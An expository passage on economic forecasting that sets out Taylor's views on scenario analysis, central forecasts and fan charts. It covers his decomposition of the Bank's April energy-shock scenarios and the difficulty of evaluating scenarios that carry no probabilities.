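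Taylor supports scenarios but thinks they cannot replace a central forecast, because they do not show which outcome is most likely and forecasters need a baseline before they can describe a departure from it. He also defends the fan chart, because the uncertainty remains without it and the forecast could look more precise than it is. From one April scenario to the next, the Bank changed both the energy shock and how strongly wages and other prices responded to it, so readers could not tell how much each mattered. Taylor separated the two effects by adding the six missing combinations, and found that the response of wages and other prices made little difference in the first year but much more in the second and third.

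Scenarios are also difficult to evaluate. One of three widely spaced paths will probably end up fairly close to the outcome, and without probabilities nobody can judge the set as a whole. Taylor suggests giving the public some guidance on how likely the different outcomes are. That would make scenarios easier to score, but forecasters would again have to estimate the odds of rare events.

Scenarios have an advantage over bands based on past errors because they let forecasters consider events that have never happened. Forecasters still have to think of the event and model its effects. A scenario of falling house prices would have been useful in 2007, but a model with no link from mortgage losses to bank lending would have predicted only a mild slowdown.
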